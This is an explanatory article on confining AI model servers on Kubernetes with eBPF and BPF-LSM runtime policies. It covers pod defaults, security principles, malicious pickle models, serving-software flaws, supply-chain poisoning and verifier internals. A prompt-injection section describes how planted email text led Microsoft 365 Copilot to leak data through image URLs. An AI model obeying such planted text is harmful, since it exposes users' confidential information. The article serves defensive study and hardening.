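# Least-privilege sandboxing of AI workloads on Kubernetes with eBPF runtime policies

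## What is a model-serving container, and what does confining it mean?

Least-privilege sandboxing of an AI workload means giving the programs that serve or use an AI model only the permissions they need and having the operating system refuse everything else. Kubernetes, an open-source system that places programs on a group of machines and restarts them when they fail, runs these programs in containers. The containers on one machine usually share a single Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Tools such as KubeArmor use eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, pre-checked programs inside the kernel, to block process launches, file accesses and network operations that an operator's policy does not allow.

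The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) is the industry body that hosts the Kubernetes project. Its annual survey, published in January, found that 66% of organisations hosting generative AI models use Kubernetes for inference, which means running a trained model to get answers from it (CNCF, 2026). The figure is a share of organisations, not of models or requests, and it excludes companies that only buy access to a model someone else hosts.

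### One request through a model server

A model server is a program that loads a trained model and uses it to answer requests. vLLM is a widely used open-source example. It receives a user's question as a web request on the port where it listens, at a path such as `/v1/chat/completions`. Python code parses the request, turns the text into tokens (numbers that stand for fragments of words) and queues it with other users' requests. A worker process then runs the model on a GPU, using weights (the numbers that training produced) that the server loaded into the GPU's memory at startup. The GPU produces the answer one token at a time, and the server turns the tokens back into text and returns it over the same connection.

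If the question includes a link to a picture, vLLM fetches the picture itself by connecting to an address the user chose. The project's own guidance, *Security*, tells operators to restrict the domains vLLM may fetch from.

To do all this, the server needs a good deal around it:

- Python code: the interpreter, vLLM, the PyTorch library and a long tail of packages they depend on, plus whatever the builder of the container image left in, often a shell and a package manager.
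- The model weights, in files that can run to hundreds of gigabytes. For a company that trained its own model they may be the most valuable thing on the machine.
- Caches. In GPU memory the server keeps intermediate results for the tokens it has processed (the key-value cache), so that it need not recompute them. On disk it may keep downloaded model files and compiled GPU code.
- Credentials, such as a password for the storage that holds the weights, the API key that clients must present, and a token for Kubernetes itself.
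- GPU device files, with names like `/dev/nvidia0`, through which a process reaches the GPU's driver in the kernel.
- Network access, in both directions.

vLLM can open more ports than the one in the example. Its processes communicate through a PyTorch component, even on one machine, and that component can open a port that listens on every network interface. PyTorch's developers left out authorisation for speed and meant the component for internal use only. On the main port, the API key protects only paths that begin with `/v1`, so vLLM's developers advise operators to put the server behind a reverse proxy, a separate program that forwards requests for chosen paths and drops the rest.

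### Containers and the kernel they share

A program can do arithmetic in its own memory without the kernel, but for nearly everything else it must make a request to the kernel, called a system call. When vLLM starts, its processes make system calls to open the weight files, launch workers and open the GPU device files. When a question arrives, they make more to accept the connection, read the bytes and send the reply. GPU work is a partial exception. Once the driver has mapped the GPU's command queues into a worker's memory, the worker can submit most computations by writing to that memory, without further system calls. The kernel can therefore control whether a process may use the GPU, but it can observe little of what the process computes there.

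A container is a group of processes to which the kernel gives a restricted view of the machine. Containers rely mainly on two kernel features. Namespaces give the processes their own process list, file tree and network interfaces, and control groups, or cgroups, limit how much processor time and memory they can use. Containers on the same machine share one kernel, unlike virtual machines, which each have their own. A process in one container cannot name a file in another, but both send their system calls to the same kernel code, so a flaw in that code can expose every container on the machine.

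In Kubernetes, a node is one machine in the cluster. A pod, the smallest unit Kubernetes schedules, is one or more containers that share a network address and can share storage volumes. The Kubernetes documentation describes their shared context as a set of namespaces, cgroups and possibly other forms of isolation. A model server often has a pod to itself or shares one with a helper such as a proxy or a log collector. An operator can declare a DaemonSet to run one copy of a program on every node, including nodes that join the cluster later. Security tools are usually deployed this way. A node's ordinary containers all share its kernel, so one copy of the tool per node can cover them all.

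Linux also limits how much power a process has over the kernel. Traditionally, the root user could do almost anything and other users could do little. Capabilities divide root's power into about forty permissions, so a process can be allowed to open a low-numbered network port without also being allowed to load kernel code. A container in privileged mode gets all of them. According to Kubernetes' *Linux kernel security constraints for Pods and containers*, privileged mode also overrides the container's system-call filter and the profiles of AppArmor and SELinux, two long-established access-control systems in the kernel.

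### What an ordinary pod may do

If a pod description gives only an image name, a command and a request for one GPU, the container's processes run as whichever user the image specifies, which is often root. Unless the operator enables user namespaces, the node's kernel also treats root in the container as user ID 0, though with fewer capabilities than root on the node itself.

The number of capabilities that processes in a container can hold depends on the container runtime, the program on each node that starts containers. In a test with Docker, devopstales' *Hardening Kubernetes with seccomp* listed fourteen. They include the ability to override file permissions, change a file's owner, create device files and craft raw network packets. A model server probably needs none of these to answer a question.

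Kubernetes also does not filter a pod's system calls unless the pod requests a filter profile or the cluster's operator has enabled a default one. Linux has had such a filter, seccomp, for many years, and container runtimes ship a default profile for it. Kubernetes' *KEP-2413* (2021) proposed a way to make that profile easy to apply everywhere, and the feature became stable in version 1.27. But the proposal warns that some workloads may break under the filter, and states that "No default profile will be applied unless configured."

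Without a network policy, a pod can also connect to any address and accept connections from any address, according to Kubernetes' *Network Policies*. An operator can restrict this with a policy, but only if the cluster's network plugin supports network policies. If it doesn't, Kubernetes still accepts the policy, but nothing enforces it.

Every pod also runs under a service account, an identity for programs rather than people, and by default Kubernetes places a token for that account in the pod under `/var/run/secrets/kubernetes.io/serviceaccount/`. Any process that can read the token can use it to authenticate to the Kubernetes API server, the program through which others inspect and change the cluster. The default account can do almost nothing there, as Kubernetes' *Service Accounts* points out, so its token is a small risk. The risk grows if someone gives the default account more rights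 for one program, because other pods that use the account get those rights too. A model server that only answers questions doesn't need the token.

Kubernetes' maintainers know that its defaults are loose. Its *Pod Security Standards* defines three levels of strictness, and the middle one, Baseline, accepts the minimal pod just described. The strictest, Restricted, requires containers to run as a non-root user with a system-call filter, prevents processes from gaining privileges, and removes all capabilities except, if needed, the one for binding to low-numbered ports. The following fragment of a pod description meets these requirements, and its settings for the token and the read-only file tree go beyond them.

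```yaml
spec:
  automountServiceAccountToken: false
  securityContext:
    runAsNonRoot: true
    seccompProfile:
      type: RuntimeDefault
  containers:
  - name: model-server
    securityContext:
      allowPrivilegeEscalation: false
      readOnlyRootFilesystem: true
      capabilities:
        drop: ["ALL"]
```

Intel's OpenVINO Model Server comes close to this by default. It starts under an unprivileged local account, and OpenVINO's *Security Considerations* suggests a read-only file system as further hardening. Servers that write caches to disk also need a writable directory, which the operator can mount separately.

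A pod that meets the Restricted standard may still start a shell if the image contains one, read every file its user can read, and connect to any address on the internet. The standard limits a process's power over the kernel but doesn't restrict which programs, files or addresses the process may use. A runtime policy sets those restrictions.

### Least privilege

Such a policy applies the principle of least privilege, under which every program and every user should "operate using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job." Saltzer and Schroeder included it among eight design principles for protecting shared computers in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Their main reason was that it limits the damage from an accident or error. They also noted that it leaves investigators fewer programs to examine when someone has misused a privilege.

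A second principle from the same list determines the form of the policy. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that access should be refused unless it is explicitly permitted, because mistakes are then easier to notice. If an operator forgets to permit something a program needs, the program fails and somebody notices, whereas forgetting to forbid something dangerous breaks nothing and may leave a gap open until an attacker finds it. An allowlist policy follows this principle by naming what is permitted and refusing the rest, with the drawback that omissions from the list break services.

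For a vLLM-like server the difference between the default and the least set looks roughly like this:

| Object | An ordinary pod permits | Serving needs |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Reading, often writing | Reading |
| Python interpreter and libraries | Reading, running, often changing | Reading and running |
| Shell, package manager, other programs | Running | Usually nothing; some servers call a compiler at start-up |
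| Service-account token | Reading | Nothing |
| GPU device files | Reading and writing | The same |
| Incoming connections | Any port, from anywhere | The serving port, from the proxy and health checks |
| Outgoing connections | Any address | Model storage at start-up; chosen media sites if users may send links |

The GPU row stays the same, and the last row depends on what the operator offers users. A person has to decide what "the job" means in the definition of least privilege before any tool can enforce it.

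Confining a model server in practice means reducing the files, programs and connections it can reach. This is a more modest goal than confinement in the older, stricter sense, which Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines as letting a borrowed program use data while "ensuring that the program cannot release the information." A model server is much like that borrowed program, since most operators did not write its code, many did not train its weights, and it reads whatever users type. But it cannot meet the strict definition, because its purpose is to send text out, and anything it can read could in principle leave in a reply.

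### Three demands on whatever does the checking

A list of permissions protects a system only as well as the mechanism that enforces it. The standard test for such a mechanism comes from a study for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to use the same computer. The study's panel assumed a malicious user who had a legitimate account and could run their own programs, whereas earlier defences had kept outsiders away from the machine. An attacker running code inside one container on a shared node is in a similar position to that user.

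*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) presented the panel's answer, the reference monitor. This component checks every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of what that program may do. In an operating system, these references are largely system calls. The textbook chapter *Access Control Fundamentals* treats them as requests by subjects, such as processes, to perform operations on objects, such as files and sockets. Anderson required three things of the checking mechanism.

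1. It must be tamper-proof. If the program under control can alter the mechanism, the checks mean nothing.
2. It must always be invoked. If some programs escape the check, Anderson argued, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the same standard themselves. By that reasoning a privileged container on a Kubernetes node belongs to the node's defences, whatever its owner intended it for.
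3. It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Attack exercises cannot replace this: a successful attack reveals a flaw, while a failed one leaves the security of the system unknown.

Anderson applied the demands to a commercial system of the time, Honeywell's GCOS III. Its hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory but suspended that check while most of the operating system's code ran on the user's behalf, so the check was not always invoked. If the operating system itself counted as the checking mechanism, the mechanism had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify.

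The Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines of source code. Only a fraction of them run on any given node, and the code that makes access decisions is a small part of that fraction. But that code shares memory with the rest of the kernel, so a serious flaw elsewhere can compromise it. Strictly, no policy enforced inside a shared Linux kernel meets the third demand. Enforcement tools differ in how much code they add to what an operator must already trust, which operations they don't check, and how easily someone on the node can switch them off.

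## How does a model server come to act against its operator?

An operator can lose control of a model server in two ways, which a kernel policy handles very differently. In a compromised workload, an attacker runs their own code, perhaps by hiding it in a file the server loads or by exploiting a bug in the server. In a manipulated workload, the server still runs the code the operator installed, but someone has steered the model into misusing its permissions, for instance by planting text for it to read.

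An intruder's code often does something the server never does, such as starting a shell, and a kernel policy can block that. But a manipulated model might send a confidential document through the email tool its operator gave it, and the system calls would look like those for any other email.

Malicious model files, flaws in serving software and poisoned packages lead to compromised workloads. Prompt injection leads to manipulated workloads, but it can also compromise them if one of the model's tools runs commands.

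### Model files that run code

A model file can be just a long table of numbers, but many contain more because PyTorch by default saves models with pickle, Python's built-in method for turning objects in memory into a file.

A pickle file is a list of instructions. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that Python rebuilds the saved object by executing these instructions in order on a small virtual machine. Many just create a number or a piece of text, but others fetch a function. According to Python's *pickle* documentation, the file holds only the names of the function and its module, and Python imports the module when it loads the file. Another instruction calls the function with arguments that are also in the file.

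Model libraries use this legitimately, for example to call a function that turns stored data back into a tensor, the kind of array in which PyTorch keeps weights. But a file can name any function, so an attacker can name one that runs shell commands and supply the command as its argument. The command then runs as the model loads, before the server answers any questions. Pickle is meant to work this way, so there is no bug to fix, and Python's documentation warns, "Only unpickle data you trust."

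Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, ran 145,000 models that users had uploaded to three public sites between 25 March and 5 May 2026, and used eBPF to record the system calls each one caused. They found 41 malicious models, all among the 105,000 they tested from Hugging Face, the largest of the sites. That is about one in 2,600 of the Hugging Face models tested.

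Ali and Case classed two of the 41 as real-world malware. One was disguised as a Qwen2 language model, which should have about 300 megabytes of weights, but its file was only 10.2 kilobytes. Loading it opened a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's machine to the attacker's through which the attacker can run commands. Hugging Face's scanners missed it for three days, and it was downloaded 108 times in that period, though not everyone who downloads a model loads it. The other was disguised as a fine-tuning add-on. It collected details of the machine, its user accounts and its environment variables, where operators often put passwords and keys, and sent them to outside addresses over an encrypted web connection. Ali and Case kept scanning Hugging Face until 19 August and found 105 more malicious models among 224,164, including two more that were real-world malware.

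The hidden code runs with the privileges of the process that loads the model, so it can reach every file and address that the model server can.

### Why scanning does not settle the matter

Hugging Face scans uploaded pickle files with PickleScan, which looks for the names of functions known to be dangerous. As Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out, nobody notices an omission from such a list until an attacker uses it. In early 2025 the security company ReversingLabs found reverse shells in two models on the site that the scanner had not flagged as unsafe. Hugging Face removed the models within 24 hours of the report and changed the scanner.

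Other scanners miss malicious models too. Of the 41 malicious models that Ali and Case found, ModelScan detected 29%, PickleScan 56%, Fickling 80% and ModelAudit 93%. Scanning is difficult partly because a scanner and the program that loads the model may interpret the same file differently. *PickleFuzzer* (Applegate and Kellas, 2026) found such differences even among the pickle modules that come with Python.

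False alarms are at least as troublesome. When Ali and Case ran the scanners on a subset of 10,000 models, the tools together flagged 565, and manual inspection confirmed eight as malicious. An operator checking every alarm would have had to examine about seventy models for each malicious one. These false alarms arise because the same function can be harmless or dangerous depending on its arguments. ModelScan, for example, flags Python's `getattr`, which looks up part of an object by name, although harmless models routinely use it.

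Scanners that consider how a file uses a function can do better. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) built one that detected all 92 malicious models in their benchmark and wrongly flagged only 0.7% of the 959 harmless ones. However, they assembled the benchmark themselves, partly from attacks that researchers had already described, and new attacks may be harder to recognise.

The alternative is to run the model in isolation and watch it, as Ali and Case did. Their tool raised no false alarms on 252 harmless files from an older collection but missed 37 of the 84 files labelled malicious. Most of those 37 did nothing harmful when run, and many only printed a message. But a file that waits for a certain date or input would also look harmless in such a test.

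### How far safer formats close this route

Using a format that cannot contain instructions is simpler. A safetensors file has a header describing each tensor, followed by the raw numbers, so the loader has no function to call. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) describes safetensors as the default format for distributing models on the company's site.

Pickle has become less common in new models. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found that about 45% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads contained a pickle model. Qin and colleagues found pickle in 9.3% of similarly popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The second figure excludes older models, which people still download. Some of the new repositories with pickle files came from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM.

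PyTorch has a safer way to load these files, `weights_only`, which permits only functions on a short allowlist and became the default in version 2.6. PyTorch's *BC-Breaking Change*, which announced the switch, cited a ByteDance intern's attack on large computing clusters as a recent example of the danger. Such an insider can tamper with files that colleagues trust.

Kellas and colleagues tested the setting on their collection of 336 models. It blocked all 84 malicious ones but refused to load 95 of the 252 harmless ones. People noticed the wrongful refusals, as Saltzer and Schroeder would have expected, but some responded by turning off the allowlist. The maintainers of flair, a text-processing library, disabled it so that their models would load. PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* recommends turning it off for older files that contain a whole model object rather than just the weights.

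According to OSV's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, a crafted file could corrupt memory and possibly run an attacker's code even with the `weights_only` safeguard on. PyTorch 2.10.0 fixed the flaw, but PyTorch's *torch.load* documentation still tells users never to load data from an untrusted source.

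Nor do the weights have to be the carrier. Some models need Python code of their own, which their makers publish in the same repository. vLLM should run such code only if the operator has switched on an option called `trust_remote_code`, but that check has failed repeatedly:

- In a flaw catalogued as CVE-2025-66448, one model repository could direct vLLM to a second and run code from it without the check, according to OSV (2026).
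- OSV's *vLLM affected by RCE via auto_map dynamic module loading during model initialization* (2026) describes another path by which code in a model repository could run when the server started.
- Two of vLLM's own files switched the option on even when the operator had explicitly refused it. NVD, the US government's National Vulnerability Database, lists this as fixed in version 0.18.0.

NVD (2026) listed a related flaw in June 2026, which version 0.22.0 fixed. A security check did nothing when Python ran in optimised mode, so a malicious model on Hugging Face could run code on the server. Storing the weights as safetensors would not have prevented any of these, because the code did not come from the weights.

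Safer formats and defaults have made the simplest attack much less likely to succeed against an up-to-date server that loads safetensors files. Operators are still exposed if they need older pickle models, run a model's own Python code or fall behind on updates.

### Flaws in the serving software

An attacker may not need to supply a model, because a model server accepts input from strangers and some of that input is complicated to process. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) describes how an attacker could execute any command on a vLLM server running a video model by sending it a link to a malicious video. The attack combined an error message that exposed memory addresses with a memory error in the code that decodes JPEG 2000 images. That code belonged to OpenCV and FFmpeg, which are general-purpose media libraries, so operators had to worry about flaws outside vLLM too.

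A default installation of vLLM requires no authentication, so anyone who could reach the server could try the attack. GitLab warns that setting an API key does not rule it out, because one of the two vulnerable entry points, Invocations, lies outside the `/v1` paths that the key protects. According to NVD, the flaw affected versions from 0.8.3 onwards, and vLLM's developers fixed it in 0.14.1.

NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server had a comparable problem in 2025. The security company Wiz found several flaws in the component that runs models written in Python. Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* reports that an attacker without an account could take complete control of the server, starting from a minor information leak. OSV (2025) lists the central flaw as fixed in version 25.07.

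Zero Day Initiative's *NVIDIA Triton Inference Server IPC Push Out-Of-Bounds Write Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) describes a Triton flaw from the Pwn2Own hacking contest. Exploiting it also required no authentication, and combined with other flaws, it let an attacker run code as root. NVIDIA addressed it in the same security bulletin.

These reports describe what an attacker could do, not how often anyone has done it. They also show how much an operator relies on updating promptly. Operators had to upgrade to get the vLLM fixes in versions 0.14.1, 0.18.0 and 0.22.0, and no fix exists for a flaw that only an attacker knows about. A runtime policy doesn't depend on knowing the flaw, because it limits what the attacker's code can do after exploiting it.

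Such code may start inside the server's own process, with the same user account and file access. It can read the weights without launching another program, and the kernel cannot easily distinguish this from the server's own reads.

### Poisoned packages and images

Python packages can run code when a program imports them, and some run code during installation. If attackers publish a malicious version of a package that a model server needs, their code runs on every server built with that version. The compromised package may be several dependencies removed from any package the operator chose.

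In December 2024 attackers compromised the automated release process of Ultralytics, a widely used image-recognition library, and published versions that installed a cryptocurrency miner. The malicious code was only in the published package, so reading the project's public source code would not have revealed it. The maintainers withdrew the first two bad versions, 8.3.41 and 8.3.42, but two more appeared within days.

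A container image presents the same problem on a larger scale, because it may include many programs and libraries that someone else assembled. Operators can specify the exact version and checksum of everything they install, which protects them from a later substitution but not from a version that was already poisoned when they chose it. Poisoned code runs from the server's first start, so if an operator writes a policy by recording what the server normally does, the policy may permit the attacker's behaviour too.

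### Prompt injection

A model server only returns text, so a manipulated model can do more than give bad answers only if another program acts on that text. In an AI agent, this program gives the model a list of tools, such as searching a mailbox or querying a database. When the model's output contains a request to use a tool, the program runs the tool and adds the result to the model's next input.

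That result may include text from an outsider. The model receives the user's request and the contents of, say, an email as one sequence of tokens, and it cannot reliably treat the request as instructions and the email as information. A sentence in the email can therefore change what the model does next.

In June 2025 the company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, an attack of this kind on Microsoft 365 Copilot, which can search a user's emails and documents. The attacker sent the user an email containing instructions for the model. If the user later asked Copilot a question that caused it to retrieve that email, the model could put confidential information in the web address of an image. The user's software then sent the information out when it fetched the image, without the user clicking anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said no customers had been affected.

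The attacker in this case did not run any program on Microsoft's or the user's machines. The attack could expose only information that Copilot could retrieve for that user, whereas code inside a compromised server can use every permission the server's process has. This difference disappears if one of the model's tools executes shell commands or Python, because the attacker's text can then be run as code. How well kernel rules can contain an agent depends partly on whether its tools run in separate processes.

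### What intruders look for

Credentials are an obvious target because they give access to other systems. McRee (2025), in *ModelScan*, added a command to a sentiment analysis model. When he ran the altered model, it read his Google Cloud credentials and still returned its prediction, so a user would have had no reason to suspect anything. One of the malicious models that Ali and Case found in 2026 looked for credentials in the root user's command history, where people sometimes leave passwords they have typed.

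If the operator trained the model, its weights may be worth more than the credentials. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerabilities Found in NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server* lists model theft and data breaches among the possible results of the attack Wiz discovered. The server has to hold users' requests in readable form while it processes them, so a breach could expose anything people have pasted in. McRee also relays a warning that hidden code could alter the model's results.

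Other intruders only want to use the hardware. In November 2025 the security company Oligo reported that attackers had taken over clusters running Ray, a framework that distributes Python programs across many machines, and were using the clusters' GPUs to mine cryptocurrency. The clusters were reachable from the internet, although Ray's developers intend it for trusted networks. An intruder who wants GPU time doesn't need access to secret files, and a model server must have access to the GPU to do its job.

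An intruder who compromises a server can also use it to reach other machines. Without a network policy, the intruder can connect from the server's pod to databases, storage and other model servers. Some of these may accept requests without a password because their operators assumed that only trusted programs could reach them. If the pod's service account has rights it doesn't need, its token may let the intruder read secrets or start new containers elsewhere in the cluster.

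## How does an eBPF program refuse an operation inside the kernel?

When an intruder's code inside a model server tries to read the pod's service-account token, the kernel runs a series of security checks before opening the file. Since 2020, Linux has let administrators attach eBPF programs to those checks. If an attached program returns an error, the kernel does not open the file.

### From source code to a running program

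eBPF is a small virtual machine inside the kernel, part of Linux since version 3.18 in December 2014. Gbadamosi, Leonardi and colleagues (2024), in *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel*, follow a program through its life. A developer usually writes it in C, and a compiler turns the C into bytecode, which consists of instructions for a simple machine with eleven registers and a fixed-size stack. A loader, which is an ordinary program with administrator's rights, passes the bytecode to the kernel through the `bpf()` system call. A part of the kernel called the verifier then examines the bytecode. If the verifier accepts it, a just-in-time compiler translates it into the processor's own instructions.

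At this point the program is in the kernel, but it won't run until the loader attaches it to a hook, a place in the kernel's code where programs can be attached. The kernel then runs the program every time it reaches that place. Loading and attaching the program doesn't require a reboot or a change to the kernel's source, so an operator can add or replace a check on a node while its GPUs are serving requests.

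The kernel represents an eBPF program's attachment as an object called a link, and the loader holds an open handle to that link. When the last handle closes, the kernel detaches the program, so enforcement could stop if the security tool crashes. To prevent this, the loader can pin the link in a special file system, which keeps the program attached after the loader exits.

### What the verifier proves

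An eBPF program runs in the kernel's memory, where a stray write could crash the node. To prevent this, the verifier checks the bytecode before the program first runs. It simulates every instruction along each possible path and records what each register could contain.

In an example from *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (2026), a register holds a number from 5 to 15, and the program tests whether it is greater than 10. On the path where the test succeeds, the verifier narrows the range to 11 to 15. If the program then used the number to pick an entry from a table of twelve, numbered 0 to 11, the verifier would reject the whole program because 12 to 15 lie outside the table, even if the number never exceeded 11 in practice.

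The verifier treats pointers similarly. A table lookup may return nothing, so a program may use the result only on a path where it has first checked that there is one, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *eBPF verifier*. Gbadamosi and colleagues add that a program must release any memory and locks it has taken, hold no more than one lock at a time, and finish. To establish that a program finishes, the verifier limits how many instructions it will explore across all paths and rejects any program that exceeds the limit. It can therefore reject a very long program even if that program would always end.

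The verifier also rejects some safe programs. *Keel* (2026) explains that the verifier tracks the range of each value separately, so it can miss relations between values, such as one number always being smaller than another. Developers of security tools have to write their checks in a form simple enough for the verifier to follow.

The verifier cannot check whether a program enforces the right policy, because it has no description of what the program is for. It accepts a program that permits every file access just as it accepts one that refuses the correct ones. *Heimdall* (Dasu, Santra and colleagues, 2026) examined 115 real eBPF programs and found nine bugs that the verifier had let through, each in a different program. One of these programs, BMC, returned 2 to let a network packet pass, but 2 means "drop" at the hook where part of BMC ran. Another, from Meta's load balancer Katran, used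 `=` instead of `==`, and so overwrote a value it should have compared.

The nine programs were for monitoring and networking, not access control, but their mistakes are not specific to networking. Two of the monitoring tools also leaked leftover kernel data to user space. Gbadamosi and colleagues write that the verifier rejects reads of stack memory that a program has not yet filled in, but Dasu and colleagues found that Linux deliberately waives this rule for programs whose loader has a certain privilege, which led to the leaks.

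The verifier's safety guarantee covers only the bytecode. *eBPF Security in the Wild* (2026) points out that the just-in-time compiler must preserve the behaviour the verifier checked, and both components have had bugs.

### Maps

An eBPF program starts afresh at every event, but it can keep its rules in maps, which are tables of keys and values in kernel memory. Maps keep their contents between runs, and both eBPF programs and ordinary programs can read and write them. A security tool can therefore load one general-purpose program and put the policy itself in a map, as KubeArmor does. The tool can then change the policy by changing the map's entries, and the verifier doesn't need to examine the program again. An eBPF program can also send a record of each violation to a logging process through a type of map called a ring buffer.

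Several eBPF programs can share a map, so a check at one hook can depend on what happened at another. *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (Galletta, 2026) describes a research system, BPFence, that uses this. One example policy targets an intruder who reads a private SSH key, connects to another machine on port 22 and then launches a program. Many legitimate services do one of these things, so the policy blocks only the full sequence. BPFence attaches a program to the hook for each operation. The first program records in a shared map that the process has opened a key, the second records a later connection to port 22, and the third blocks any launch after that and ends the process. Galletta notes that widely used tools such as AppArmor check each operation without regard to earlier ones.

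### One file open, step by step

An LSM hook is a point where the kernel calls its Linux Security Modules (LSMs), such as AppArmor and SELinux, to decide whether an operation may proceed. BPF-LSM is the module that passes this decision to eBPF programs. There are hooks for opening files, launching programs, creating network connections and many other operations. *Impedance matching for BPF and LSM* (Edge, 2020) counted 230 hooks in early 2020, of which SELinux used 202.

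A bug report, OSV's *CVE-2026-74338 affecting package kernel 6.6.159.1-1* (2026), happens to include a record of the kernel functions that were active when an eBPF program ran during a file open. With those names, the intruder's attempt on the token goes like this:

1. The process makes the system call `openat` and gives the address in its memory where the file's path is written. The kernel copies the path into its own memory.
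2. The function `path_openat` follows the path from directory to directory, including any symbolic links (files that merely point to another file), until it arrives at an actual file. The kernel also checks the ordinary Unix permissions here. If they forbid the access, the attempt ends.
3. Two more functions, `vfs_open` and `do_dentry_open`, begin to set up the kernel's record of an open file.
4. Before the file system opens the file, `do_dentry_open` calls `security_file_open`. This is the LSM hook, and it calls each active security module in turn.
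5. When BPF-LSM's turn comes, a short piece of machine code called a trampoline passes the hook's arguments to the attached eBPF program. The program can find the file's path from these arguments, look up the path and the container in a map, and return a number.
6. If the number is an error code, the functions pass it back up the chain and `openat` fails. The process receives no handle for the file. In Python, the intruder's code would get a `PermissionError`.

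In this record the program was attached to a cgroup, which added one more function call between the trampoline and the program.

The hook in step 4 runs only when a process opens a file. A process that already has the file open can keep reading it without passing this hook, although the kernel has a separate hook for reads and writes. If an operator attaches a policy after vLLM has opened its weight files, a rule against opening them will not stop that process from reading them. Similarly, a rule can stop a worker from opening `/dev/nvidia0`, but once the worker has opened it, most of the computations it submits pass no hook.

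### What the return value means

*LSM BPF Programs*, in the Linux kernel documentation, gives a short example involving `mprotect`. A process uses this system call to change the permissions on part of its own memory, for instance to make data executable. The version below applies the same test with different variable names and comments.

```c
SEC("lsm/file_mprotect")
int BPF_PROG(protect_heap, struct vm_area_struct *region,
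             unsigned long requested, unsigned long applied, int earlier)
{
    struct mm_struct *memory = region->vm_mm;

    if (earlier != 0)    /* an earlier program has refused */
        return earlier;

    if (region->vm_start >= memory->start_brk &&
        region->vm_end <= memory->brk)
        return -EPERM;   /* refuse */

    return 0;            /* allow */
}
```

The first line names the hook. The argument `region` describes the part of memory that the process wants to change, and `earlier` is the return value of any eBPF program that already ran at the same hook. If that program refused, this one passes the refusal on. Otherwise, it checks whether the region lies within the heap (`start_brk` to `brk`), where a process keeps much of its working data. If so, it returns `-EPERM`, the kernel's code for "operation not permitted". The documentation's version omits the final `return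 0`, so C does not define what it returns for memory outside the heap.

An eBPF program allows an operation by returning zero and refuses it by returning an error code. Tools implement audit mode by having the program record the operation in a buffer and then return zero. The same program can enforce the policy by returning an error code instead.

BPF-LSM itself permits everything until someone attaches a program, because the empty functions that fill its hooks return zero. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended the opposite default. An allowlist policy therefore needs a program that returns an error for anything its map doesn't list.

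The convention reverses when an administrator attaches an LSM program to a single cgroup, so that it runs only for the processes in that group, such as those of one container. eBPF Docs' *Program type BPF_PROG_TYPE_LSM* warns that for these programs 0 refuses and 1 allows. A developer who copied `return 0` from an ordinary LSM program into one for a cgroup would refuse operations they meant to allow. This resembles the bug in BMC, where the meaning of a number also depended on the hook.

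### Working alongside AppArmor and SELinux

Most nodes already run AppArmor or SELinux. BPF-LSM can run alongside either, since the kernel calls the active modules one after another at each hook. Edge explains that the first refusal blocks the operation, and the kernel doesn't call the remaining modules. Slides from the 2020 Linux Plumbers Conference show this loop in the kernel's code, which stops at the first nonzero return value.

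BPF-LSM normally comes last in the order, after AppArmor, so its programs run only for operations that AppArmor has already permitted. An eBPF program can refuse these operations, but it cannot override a refusal by AppArmor. Changing the order would not alter this, because if the eBPF program ran first and returned zero, the kernel would still call AppArmor, which could refuse.

This makes BPF-LSM fairly safe for an operator to add, because no mistake in an eBPF policy can loosen an AppArmor or SELinux profile. An overly strict policy can still break the model server. When a KubeArmor policy "allows" a file, this means only that KubeArmor won't refuse access to it. If the server still can't open the file, the cause may be an AppArmor profile or ordinary file permissions, which a KubeArmor policy cannot override.

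### Why the place of the check matters

An eBPF program can also run at the start of a system call, where many monitoring tools watch. But for `openat`, the program can identify the file there only by a pointer to its path, which is stored in the process's own memory. The process can change the path after the program reads it but before the kernel copies it, so the program may check a different path from the one the kernel opens. This is called a time-of-check to time-of-use problem.

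The text may mislead even if nobody changes it. Aqua Security's *Using LSM Hooks with Tracee to Overcome Gaps with Syscall Tracing*, about the company's monitoring tool Tracee, gives an example in which a file called `python` was a symbolic link to a malicious program. The system call record showed `./python`, while the LSM hook record showed the program that ran. Relative paths such as `../../directory/file` cause similar confusion because their meaning depends on the process's current directory.

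By the time the kernel reaches the LSM hook, it has resolved the path, and the hook's argument refers to the file it found. The eBPF program therefore examines the same object that the kernel is about to open. The program runs as part of the open operation, so the kernel waits for its result.

The resolved path can differ from the one the policy's author expects, however. Inside a pod, `/var/run/secrets/kubernetes.io/serviceaccount/token` is a symbolic link that leads to a file in a directory with a date in its name. Kubernetes replaces that directory when it renews the token. In many images, `/var/run` is also a link, to `/run`. A rule for the exact path in Kubernetes' documentation might therefore never match, but a rule for everything under the resolved service-account directory would.

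LSM hooks also save developers from listing every system call that has the same effect. Linux has more than one call for launching a program, including `execve` and `execveat`, and may gain others. *Kernel Runtime Security Instrumentation* (Singh, 2019) argues that a tool watching system calls can easily miss a new one, while all launches trigger the same LSM hooks. This only partly meets Anderson's requirement that a checking mechanism always be invoked, because, as Aqua Security points out, some system calls have no LSM hook.

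An eBPF program can run at the right point in the kernel and still be unable to refuse an operation. Aqua Security says Tracee observes LSM hooks through kprobes, a debugging facility that can run an eBPF program at almost any kernel function. This gives Tracee the resolved path, but Galletta classes kprobes as observation-only, along with tracepoints, which are fixed observation points in the kernel. A program that only observes can raise an alarm or kill the process, but the forbidden operation may already have taken effect. BPFence's compiler rejects any policy that tries to block an event BPFence can only observe. Galletta complains that the policy formats of existing tools provide no such check.

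### How BPF-LSM entered Linux

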